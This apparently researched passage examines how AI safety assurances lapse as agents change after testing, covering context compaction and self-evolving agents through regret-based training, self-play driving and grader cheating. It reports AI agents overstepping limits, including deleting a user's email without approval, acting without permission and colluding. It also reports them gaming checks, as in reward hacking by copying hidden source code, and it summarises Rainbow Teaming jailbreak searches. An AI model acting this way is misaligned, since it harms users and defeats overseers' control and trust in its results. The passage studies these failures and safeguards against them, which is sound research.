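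Most of the evidence about the case comes from Yue's own posts, and accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox. Yue had also removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* she wonders whether she missed one.

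In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without approval. Afterwards, when it received a message that told it to continue but did not authorise deletion, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%). This supports Yue's explanation, although losing the rule usually didn't lead to a deletion. When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

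The researchers then tested 15 such rules in three kinds of long conversation. Summaries kept 17% of the rules on average, but more when the text was short. In one kind of conversation, about 90% of rules survived the compaction of 10,000 tokens, far more than at 100,000, so tests with short histories don't reliably predict results with long ones.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on tasks that took hours. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program without its source code, under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no derivative work. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth about 2.65. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a missing rule stays missing unless somebody restates it.

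Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51. Compacting more often did not measurably change the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation, so the task scores did not reflect their loss.

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. The summaries lost 6% of the requests about what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

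Lost rules don't explain all the misconduct, because agents that cheated in the rebuilding task had begun before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to copy it into its summary, so cheating could cause the loss of a rule as well as result from it.

Keeping rules apart from the summary helps. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out each rule as the user typed it, and software attached the full list after every compaction. More than 90% of the rules survived, and agents chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice checks, up from about 54%. Even at 96%, an agent that faces such a choice every day would be more likely than not to break a rule within 17 days. For actions that can't be undone, such as deleting email, it is safer to have the mail program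 block them until the owner confirms, because that works whether or not the agent remembers the rule.

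## Agents that keep changing after they were tested

An agent that loses a rule during compaction is otherwise the same agent that was tested. Other agents, which researchers call self-evolving, change much more. They save lessons from past jobs, write tools for later use, rearrange the steps of their work or train their own networks further. Every assurance is about a particular agent, and after enough changes the agent in use is no longer the one that was tested.

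The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) divides such an agent into model, memory, tools and workflow. It recommends checking safety when the agent adopts a change and again when it uses the changed part, because something safe to store may be unsafe to use in a new situation.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues also state their definition of an open-ended system in symbols. An observer watches the system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs, programs or new versions of an agent. After seeing t artifacts, the observer has a model for predicting later ones, and ℓ(t, T) is that model's error, or loss, on artifact T. Writing E for the average over chance, a system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

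- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at time t, there will always be later artifacts that are harder to predict.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more artifacts makes any given later one easier to predict.

Even a dull system can meet both conditions. Suppose a counter sits on an endless row of squares and moves one square left or right after each coin toss. At step t, the best forecast of its position at step T is its current square, with an average squared error of T − t. This error grows as T gets later, which meets the novelty condition, and shrinks as t approaches T, which meets the learnability condition.

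Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them. Hughes and colleagues also describe AdA, an agent trained on simulated 3D tasks, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

### Does novelty imply harm?

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what a designer wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control. Designers have less control in open-ended search than in ordinary training, because they often reward something they only hope will lead to the result they want, instead of trying to reward that result itself. Ecoffet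 and colleagues think much of what people value, such as love and justice, exists because humans stopped pursuing only what evolution rewarded, so they don't treat every departure from the reward as a failure.

Sheth and colleagues, who call an output acceptably safe if its risk is at most ε, also define how such a certification fails over time. They write the risk of a future artifact A as R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t], where h is the harm it does and M_t is what the observer knows at time t. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* with

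R_t(A at t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A at t*) > ε.

Suppose the counter does damage whenever it is more than 10 squares from its starting point, and ε is 5%. Calculated at the start, the risk is zero for step 5, because the counter can't get that far by then, and about 27% for step 100. A certificate for step 5 would be correct, but nobody should rely on it at step 100, where the risk is well above ε.

Both risks in this definition depend on what the observer knew at time t, so a careful tester could predict the failure and put an expiry date on the certificate. The definition does not cover a worse case, in which the later risk looked acceptable at time t but turned out not to be.

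Sheth and colleagues then argue from novelty to a loss of safety guarantees, in roughly these steps:

1. An open-ended system will always produce later artifacts that a fixed observer predicts less well.
2. A worse prediction means that the observer gave the artifact a lower probability.
3. People who can't predict what a system will produce can't tell in advance whether it will be harmful.
4. So nobody can be sure in advance that an open-ended system will stay safe.

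The first step is true by definition, but only for an observer who has stopped learning. Somebody who looks at the counter before every toss is never wrong by more than one square, however long it runs. (Learnability doesn't guarantee this for every system. If the counter's moves kept getting longer, even this observer's errors would grow.)

The second step is true of a single prediction but can fail for averages. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 50% has an average logarithmic loss of 0.69. A model that gives it 90% half the time and 20% the other half has a worse average loss, 0.86, but a higher average probability, 55%. Stating the conclusion in terms of loss would close this small gap.

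The third step is the weak one, because novelty alone doesn't imply harm. If no square is dangerous, the counter is just as unpredictable but harmless. AlphaGo's new strategies surprised experts, but the worst they could do was lose a game of Go. The argument holds only if harmful artifacts are also within the system's reach and nothing outside the system will stop them. This is often the case for an agent with access to email, money or a laboratory.

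Sheth and colleagues concede part of this. They also define certification for alignment, using a loss that measures departure from human values, and say this version doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Several of their proposed remedies, such as keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, work by limiting what the system can reach.

### When experience teaches bad habits

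In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested experimentally whether real agents get worse as they learn. The agents' networks stayed fixed while a record of their past choices and rewards built up in the prompt. They call the point at which this experience outweighs earlier training the "alignment tipping process".

In one experiment, agents solving maths problems lost 0.7 points for using a coding tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If an agent would get an easy problem right either way, it scored half a point more by skipping the tool. On a hard problem, using the tool raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

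The researchers gave the agents easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning. Over five rounds, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2% and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without that training, the same model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so it ended up more accurate than the trained version despite starting out less accurate. The experiment shows a trained preference fading without any change to the network, though the preference was for a useful work habit rather than a rule against harm.

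In another experiment, eight agents played a game in which each chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while the capital of the others stayed the same. Colluding therefore raised an agent's expected capital when its chance of success was above one half.

When four agents had to collude to succeed, training against collusion cut the initial rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. If agents collude independently at that lower rate, an agent that joins in succeeds about 48% of the time, close to break-even. If six colluders were needed, it would succeed only 6% of the time. Consistent with these estimates, collusion spread over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough and declined, often to almost nothing, when six or eight were needed. In one run that required four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven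 to eight.

Alignment held up in the third experiment, in which two groups bargained over a number that one wanted to raise and the other wanted to lower. Agents trained to stick to their group's side rarely departed from it over six rounds, while untrained agents did so more and more often. Han and colleagues conclude that experience erodes alignment. Their results support the narrower claim that this happens when breaking the rule benefits the agent and the agent sees that benefit.

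### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended harmful results. The paper looks for it in each of the four parts of an agent. The table shows how two kinds of change affected responses to requests for harmful code. In the memory test, a coding agent had saved lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. In the workflow test, software had rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve the agent's programming score. The last column shows the effect of adding a short instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories only as references.

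| Part changed | Measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow looked innocent. It generated three answers and combined them by choosing the best. But if each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, all three are refusals only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. A step that prefers detailed answers will usually pick one that isn't a refusal, which would explain most of the drop to 5.6%. (Three answers to the same request aren't really independent, so the close match may be partly luck.)

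Some changes were gradual and others sudden. When two models trained themselves on coding problems they had made up, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent that learned only from memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to associate refunds with good ratings. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have reported a stable agent, though the timing is approximate because the researchers ran ten test queries every ten rounds.

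Tools can also become unsafe when an agent uses them for a new purpose. One agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

There is weaker evidence on how common such failures are. In one test, leading models with memories chose a harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without memories. But the researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases. The test shows that a misleading history can corrupt an agent, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such a history in ordinary work.

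### Permission checks that went out of date

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) could compare every changed program with an unchanged original, called the founder. The founder carries out requests such as reading a file, and checks with a permission service before each action. In every generation, a language model proposes two revisions, with instructions to reduce running costs without weakening any rule. The environment keeps its own record of actions, so a program can't hide an unauthorised one. A program that refuses every request doesn't count as correct.

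A full permission check uses 12 units and performing an action uses 1, so the founder uses 10 × 13 = 130 units for ten requests with the same digital pass. An editor can reduce this to 32. The revised program makes one full check and records the pass's version number, which takes 1 unit to look up. For each later request, it only confirms that the number hasn't changed. This was safe under the original rules, and the revised programs passed every test.

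After four generations, the researchers changed the rules so that one person's permission could depend on another's. If a manager shares access with an assistant and then loses it, the assistant loses it too, but the version number on the assistant's pass stays the same, so a program that relies on that number keeps acting without permission. In another version of the experiment, a file could be reclassified above the level that the pass allowed. No earlier test had included either situation.

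By then, each of three editors had produced 24 programs. Of the programs from GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were now unsafe. None from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unsafe, but they tended to miss permitted work. The programs from Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The founder also remained correct in all 72 cases, because it still queried the permission service every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best record when the rules stayed the same. In a separate set of 66 runs on related tasks, every program selected from its revisions was correct for 12 generations, while 45 of Qwen3 Coder's 66 runs included an unsafe program at some point. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably better at finding shortcuts that the old rules allowed, so its programs depended more on those rules. Its perfect record under fixed rules was therefore not evidence that its programs would survive a rule change.

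### Old scores and current tests

These failures were easy to repair. When the system kept editing its current program and running the new tests, every history ended with a correct program. The problems came from archives, where many self-improving systems store past programs with their scores and choose among them later. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories with components from two such systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and changed the rules after eight edits.

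When programs kept their old scores, the system left the same unsafe program running in 22 of the 48 histories, up to the hundredth edit. All 22 archives contained a correct alternative. In one case, the program from edit 3 would have scored zero on the new tests, but its old score of 0.108 still ranked it above correct programs from edits 9 and 13.

The remedy, called current validation, is to run today's tests on stored programs before choosing one. In the 72 earlier histories, testing only the program that the editor would revise next left 22 unsafe programs running at the end, while testing the program that would run left none, at least as measured by the standard tests.

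The researchers also wrote independent tests with longer chains of permission, several passes and interleaved requests. They did not show these tests to the editors or use them in selection. The table gives results for the 48 archive histories.

| How the system chose a program | Unsafe on standard tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores, 60 edits | 22 | 25 | 6 |
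| Scores refreshed after the change, 60 edits | 0 | 3 | 43 |
| Old scores, 100 edits | 22 | 24 | 9 |
| Current tests, 100 edits | 0 | 6 | 42 |

One of the three unsafe programs in the second row stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the number, which made the old decision on request B look up to date. The standard tests never included requests in that order.

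### When every program fails

An unsafe program can also stay in use after a test detects its failure. Some systems keep the current program whenever no revision passes, even if the current program has failed too. The researchers found 14 cases, with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editor, in which the current program and both revisions failed. In all 14, the system remained unsafe if it kept the current program and became safe again if it went back to the founder.

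An older program is a safe fallback only if it passes the current tests. In each of 72 histories, the most recent program that had passed all the old tests was run under the new rules; 20 of these programs were unsafe and 15 made other errors. Validated rollback therefore retests old programs and runs one that passes, or pauses if none does. In 24 other histories, a new rule made every existing program invalid, including the founder. The editor found a repair within one generation in 23 of them and within two in the other, where pausing avoided a generation of unauthorised actions.

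The safeguards reduced the savings but did not eliminate them. In the main study of 288 runs, where the rules did not change, validated rollback always produced a correct final program and reduced running costs by an average of 43.5%. Running the full tests from the start reduced them by 43.4%. Cost-cutting with neither safeguard saved 60.9%, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were correct, and some of the savings came from skipping necessary checks.

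These figures leave out the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work, testing costs more than it saves. With 100 batches per version, total costs under validated rollback were still about 35% below the founder's. In the histories where the permission rules changed, testing programs before running them left savings of 36.4%.

In the experiment, the new tests arrived with the new rule, an important advantage that real deployments may lack. A real permission service might change months before anybody writes a test for it, and current validation gives no protection in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the tests judge correctly and that the editor never changes. In a smaller trial with airline and retail service agents, they found no clear sign that unauthorised proposals became more common as the agents evolved.

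### What it takes to renew an assurance

Renewing an assurance starts with a written list of what it assumes. The shortcut in this experiment assumed that a permission can't change unless the version number does. If the test record had stated this assumption, the engineers who introduced shared permissions would have had a reason to check it. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules each test result relied on and testing again when a relevant dependency changes.

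A changed dependency should trigger new tests, as should an incident, a new kind of user or any change the agent makes to itself. Because triggers can be missed, an expiry date is a sensible backup. According to *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), withdrawing an agent's permissions as its dependencies change is still an open problem. The agent also must not control the tests. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that a system that revises its own learning procedure should be unable to relax the checks used to evaluate the revision.

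Small risks also add up over repeated tests. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, the chance that at least one of 20 bad updates gets through is 64%. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) instead makes all of an agent's updates share a fixed error budget, much as the tests in the train's adaptive shield do. A budget of 5% could be divided by allowing update number k an error of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which adds up to 5% over an endless series. The first update would be allowed 2.5%, and the hundredth about 0.0005%. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, the first update would need about 370 tests without a failure, and the hundredth about 1,200. That much testing is practical for many agents, but it works only if the tests resemble the agent's future work.

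Safety assurances often don't survive when agents keep changing after they were tested. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the share of harmful updates that agents adopted, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agents then missed 16.5% of the improvements they could have made. Results from the tests used to choose updates matched results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that data used to select an update should not also count as independent confirmation of it.

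A renewed assurance needs a fallback that has passed the current tests, and a rule for what happens if nothing passes. Going back to an old version restores the program but can't recover a deleted email or a payment already sent. It also won't help a robot if the old program doesn't suit its new gripper. Pausing is a good last resort when stopping is safe. Otherwise the agent needs another tested behaviour, such as pulling over if it is driving a car.

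### Safety cases that change after release

Developers of large AI models are beginning to treat safety cases in a similar way. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a single certification. It gives several reasons for revising one, including new ways to get around a model's safeguards and changes that have nothing to do with the model. If another step in building a weapon becomes easier, for example, the same answer from the same model becomes more dangerous. Feakins and colleagues likewise want safety cases to track a system's abilities throughout its life.

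A safety case that developers keep updating in this way is called a dynamic safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains why such a case is hard to maintain. Somebody has to collect evidence continuously, check it, and record which version of the system it describes. A busy system may produce more evidence than people can review, and no common standards exist for updating the argument automatically when the system's behaviour changes.

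OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, so the model didn't keep running based on its old test results. The incident led to a review, and OpenAI used the failures to design new tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Developers would then check safety when the model changes, instead of waiting for release. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

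A company that adopts such a process still has to decide what the agent may do while its safety case is out of date. Rewriting the safety case may take weeks, and an agent that updates its memory after every job can change many times in that period. In the meantime, the company can run the last version that passes the current tests, restrict the agent to reversible actions, or switch it off.

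## Whether training on varied games makes assurances last

Retesting an agent after every change is slow, and somebody has to notice the change first. Many researchers would rather train the agent in so many different games that a new rule or player becomes one more variation on what it knows. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. The setting where an agent will work is more varied than any fixed game.
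2. An agent that trains on enough variety learns general strategies instead of habits that suit one game.
3. The variety in training covers what the agent will meet after release, or comes close enough for its strategies to carry over.

The log files in an unexpected encoding and the driverless forklifts illustrate the first premise. Samvelyan builds a strong case on it, arguing that an agent that has mastered a fixed set of challenges has nothing left to learn from them, and that nobody can write by hand all the situations the real world will produce. He concludes that the challenges should come from a process that keeps inventing new ones as the agent improves. Hughes and colleagues suggest using large language models in that process, since models trained on human writing can help pick out new tasks that people would find interesting. In this version the set of games keeps growing, so later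 training may cover situations that earlier training missed.

### How programs invent games

POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers, each on its own obstacle course. The program periodically makes altered copies of the courses, for example with wider gaps or taller stumps, and keeps the copies that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. These swaps help because a skill needed on one course is sometimes easier to learn on another.

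*Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) describes POET's output as a population of specialists, each expert in a different part of the range of levels. POET doesn't produce one agent that can handle every level, so whoever releases a walker has to know what terrain it will face.

In 2021, DeepMind introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world for training a single agent on many tasks. Each task combines a landscape, objects and a goal, and other players may have goals of their own. According to Hughes and colleagues, the second version has 25 billion possible tasks, and training favours the ones the agent can learn most from.

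In unsupervised environment design, a designer leaves some of a game's settings open, such as where the walls go, and a program chooses them. Each complete set of choices is called a level. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) explains why the obvious ways of choosing levels work badly. Blocks placed at random almost never form a maze. A program that looks for the levels where the agent scores worst will wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a level nobody could solve.

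Their method, PAIRED, looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible:

1. A level builder places the start, the goal and the walls.
2. The agent in training and a second agent each play the level several times.
3. The program subtracts the first agent's average score from the second agent's best score. The difference is an estimate of regret, with the best policy for that level as the benchmark.
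4. Training rewards the first agent for making this difference small, and rewards the builder and the second agent for making it large.

An impossible maze gives the builder no reward, because both agents fail. Once the first agent can solve the easy mazes, the builder has to build harder ones to get a reward.

### Minimax regret with two policies and three levels

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, and training can produce only two policies. One heads straight for the goal and the other follows the wall. A policy's regret on a level is how far its score falls below that of the better policy on that level.

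| Level | Score, straight | Score, wall | Regret, straight | Regret, wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Maze | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret over a stated set of levels is smallest. Here that is following the wall, with a largest regret of 3 instead of 5. (A robot that chose at random, following the wall five times in eight, would do better still, with a largest expected regret of 1.875.)

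Other ways of comparing the two policies give different results. If 90% of training levels are open rooms and the rest are split equally among the other types, heading straight averages 9.05 and following the wall averages 6.6, so ordinary training would favour heading straight. Comparing worst scores produces a tie, since both policies score 0 when the goal is walled off.

If the robot could see the whole level before it started, it could always use the right policy and have no regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) starts from that case. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, the same problem as in CoinRun.

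Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.02 of the best possible average may well produce that mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after release, the mouse's average loss can reach 0.9. Training that gets within 0.02 of the smallest possible worst-case regret instead produces a mouse that loses at most 0.02 on average, however the mix of mazes changes.

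Real training only approximates this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained with current regret-based methods were less prone to learn the wrong goal than agents trained on random levels, but sometimes still learned it. The guarantee for PAIRED also applies only if the learners reach an equilibrium, which they may never do. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that provably converges and that beat earlier methods in two of three test environments.

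### Tests on mazes, race tracks and football

In early results from 2020, PAIRED's agents solved one hard, human-designed maze in 40% of trials and another in 18%, rates that look modest now. Agents trained on random levels never solved either maze.

Samvelyan extended the approach to two-player games with MAESTRO, which chooses the opponent and the level together. An opponent that attacks head-on may be most dangerous in an empty arena, while a defensive one may be harder to beat among winding corridors. In his worked example, picking the worst level and the worst opponent separately gives a pairing with a regret of 0.4, but another pairing has a regret of 0.6. MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training. For each copy, it stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret against that copy is highest, and it trains the agent mostly on the worst of these pairings.

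The agents then played laser tag in 13 arenas and raced on 21 Formula 1 tracks, none of which they had seen in training, against agents trained by six other methods. MAESTRO's agents had the best overall results in both games. They even beat specialists that had trained only on the arena or track used for the test, which is good evidence that variety in training produces general strategies. But only the layouts and opponents were new, and the experiment measured skill. The closest it came to measuring safety was recording how long the cars spent on the grass beside the track.

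Varied training can also leave large weaknesses even when the rules stay fixed. TiZero, a football program, trained for 45 days against versions of itself on a hand-made series of match situations, and its developers said it had mastered the 11-a-side game. Samvelyan's search method, MADRID, looked for starting positions where a weaker program, usually an earlier version of TiZero, would have done better in its place. The weaker program did better in about 90% of the positions the search picked out, although TiZero was stronger from random positions. TiZero passed to team-mates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal.

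One experiment in the thesis did measure safety. It used Rainbow Teaming, a program that evolves prompts to get harmful answers from a language model. The program fills a grid in which each cell combines a kind of harm, such as criminal planning, with a style of attack, such as role play. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023, 92% of the prompts worked. The researchers trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them, after which only 0.3% of another 300 worked. When they repeated the search on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked. The model had not seen the 300 held-out prompts in training, but they targeted weaknesses that the training had just repaired. As in Go, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded far more often than attacks developed before it.

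### Driving among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of the argument. In its simulator, GigaFlow, up to 150 road users at a time share one neural network. The simulator varies their size, their type and how heavily their rewards penalise things like running red lights, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run the lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each has access to its own settings but not the others', so it has to cope with whatever they do. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres on eight synthetic maps, which the simulator also stretched, sheared and mirrored.

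The researchers then tested the driver in three outside simulators without further training. In each one, it beat the best earlier program, even though that program had been built for that particular test.

| Test | Other traffic | Collisions or other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based cars and staged hazards | Beat earlier programs; many remaining penalties came from gridlock or sudden pedestrians |
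| nuPlan | Cars steered by a simple formula | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, none judged the driver's fault |
| Waymax | Similar cars, on paths that human drivers took | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, 5 judged avoidable and the driver's fault |
| Long runs in GigaFlow | Copies of the same driver, all set to put safety first | One incident per 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km |

These tests measured safety as well as skill. During training, the driver had never encountered human driving data, the real road maps in nuPlan and Waymax, or the formulas that controlled the other cars.

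The figure of 17.5 years is a self-play score, however, like the high Hanabi scores of agents that had trained together. Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 add up to less than 4,410 kilometres. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one every 880 kilometres or so, compared with one incident every 3 million kilometres when the agent drives among copies of itself. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some Waymax scenes contain perception errors or cars that behave absurdly, but an agent's safety evidently depends a great deal on the other drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare their 3 million kilometres with about 829,000 per police-reported crash for American drivers, who have to deal with drivers different from themselves.

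Later work suggests that the variety mattered as well as the distance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that 100 billion steps of self-play alone did not prepare a driver for traffic that behaved differently, and credits GigaFlow's varied rewards with closing that gap. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes GigaFlow-style drivers trained on a map of a single city, Tartu, Estonia. They fell short of GigaFlow's drivers on outside tests. They also exploited a loophole at stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Their training was also smaller in scale, so the single map may not be the main reason.

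Self-play may not be essential. In *DriveZero* (2026), a driver that trained as the only learner in mixed traffic did about as well as one that trained with copies of itself. People may also still differ from the partners an agent trains with. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play can behave unlike humans and fail to coordinate safely with them.

### What the generator leaves out

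A minimax-regret guarantee covers a stated set of levels, each of which is a setting of the generator. Suppose the building where the robot works hires a receptionist, who opens the door only to robots that have asked for a pass. A robot that asked would score 10. Both policies in the example score 0, so the wall-following robot has a regret of 10, above its guaranteed maximum of 3. The guarantee still holds for the three original levels, but more training on them wouldn't help, because none of them rewards asking for a pass.

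Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theorem covers any change in how often levels occur, but only "within the specified level space". They also assume that training can include the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

GigaFlow's training covered some changes but not others. Some of the nuPlan scenes come from places that drive on the left, and the training already covered this change because mirroring a map turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. It did not cover the way pedestrians move. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GigaFlow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move according to the same model of a steered vehicle, which can't step sideways or turn on the spot as a person can. *TerraZero* (2026) makes a similar criticism. A designer can fix this by adding a better model of walking, but only after noticing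 that it is missing.

New institutions are probably harder to add to training than new ways of moving. For example, a city might let remote operators take control of cars in an emergency, or let some vehicles reserve a lane. GigaFlow's rewards concern goals, collisions, lanes, signals and smooth driving, and no setting of these rewards creates an authority whose instructions change who may go where.

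Varied training does seem to help agents generalize somewhat along the dimensions that the generator already has. Samvelyan ran PAIRED in a five-by-five room where the builder could place walls, lava, a monster and a locked door. The agents got better at much larger, unseen layouts, but those layouts contained the same elements.

The proposal from open-endedness researchers is stronger than a fixed list of settings because a language model could in principle write the receptionist into a level. But *PACE* (2026) notes that an agent can train on only a small subset of a large space of levels, so the agent may never meet a situation that the language model could write.

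The invented levels also have to be scored correctly. When Samvelyan and colleagues had Rainbow Teaming optimize directly for a safety classifier's score, it learned to produce prompts that the classifier scored highly but a second judge rated as less effective. In a cybersecurity test, the automatic grader counted every generated prompt as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94% of them. If the grader makes mistakes, a generator that can describe any situation may train an agent to behave wrongly in the very situations the training was meant to cover.

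For an agent trained on varied games, the written list of an assurance's assumptions should include the settings of the generator that produced those games. If no setting would reproduce a new rule or player, the old results don't cover it.

### Adapting instead of covering

Supporters of varied training can reply that its main point is to teach an agent how to learn new games, rather than to cover every situation in advance. An agent that has met millions of unfamiliar games may then be able to learn how to deal with a receptionist without having met one in training.

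The best-known evidence is AdA, the agent trained in XLand's second version. Hughes and colleagues say it adapts to new 3D tasks at a human level. As training went on, it could handle a wider range of held-out tasks, some at the first attempt and others after a few. But the held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and Hughes and colleagues think AdA's progress slowed partly because those tasks were not rich enough. The language models that worked out the rules of an office where stealing lunches leads to promotion may be better evidence, since those rules contradicted much of what the models had learned.

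Driving research offers limited support for the idea that training on varied games makes assurances last. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) presents a method that adapts a driving agent to a new city through self-play on that city's map. The method doesn't require local driving data, but the agent adapts before the car goes into use. The changed agent needs its own tests, and the method helps only with changes already on the map. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) likewise reports that driving skill learned in simulation carried over to real-world observations after light retraining of the perception system.

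The reply is good for skill but weaker for safety, because an agent that adapts during use usually has to fail first. In the puzzle with the key and the hammer, even an ideal player needed two failures before switching tools. If a company releases 1,000 such agents and they don't share what they learn, one rule change leads to 2,000 failures. That would be acceptable if the agents were opening locked chests, but not if they were driving cars.

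## Language-model agents and driverless cars outside their tests

After learning to predict text, many language models are trained on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. This makes them game-trained agents, because the program's score serves the same purpose as a win or a loss.

### Cheating the grader

A grader can check only for signs of good work, which an agent can sometimes produce without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI describes an example from its own training in a technical report on a July 2026 incident. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code. It found a fault in the set-up that let it read that code, copied it into its answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

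Tasks that nobody can solve honestly make this worse. Suppose an agent attempts such a task eight times, failing honestly seven times and passing once by cheating. Under GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average for its group, the cheating attempt scores 7/8 above average and the honest ones score below it. More practice on this task can only teach the agent to cheat. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says it is hard to make sure every task has an honest solution at the scale of its training.

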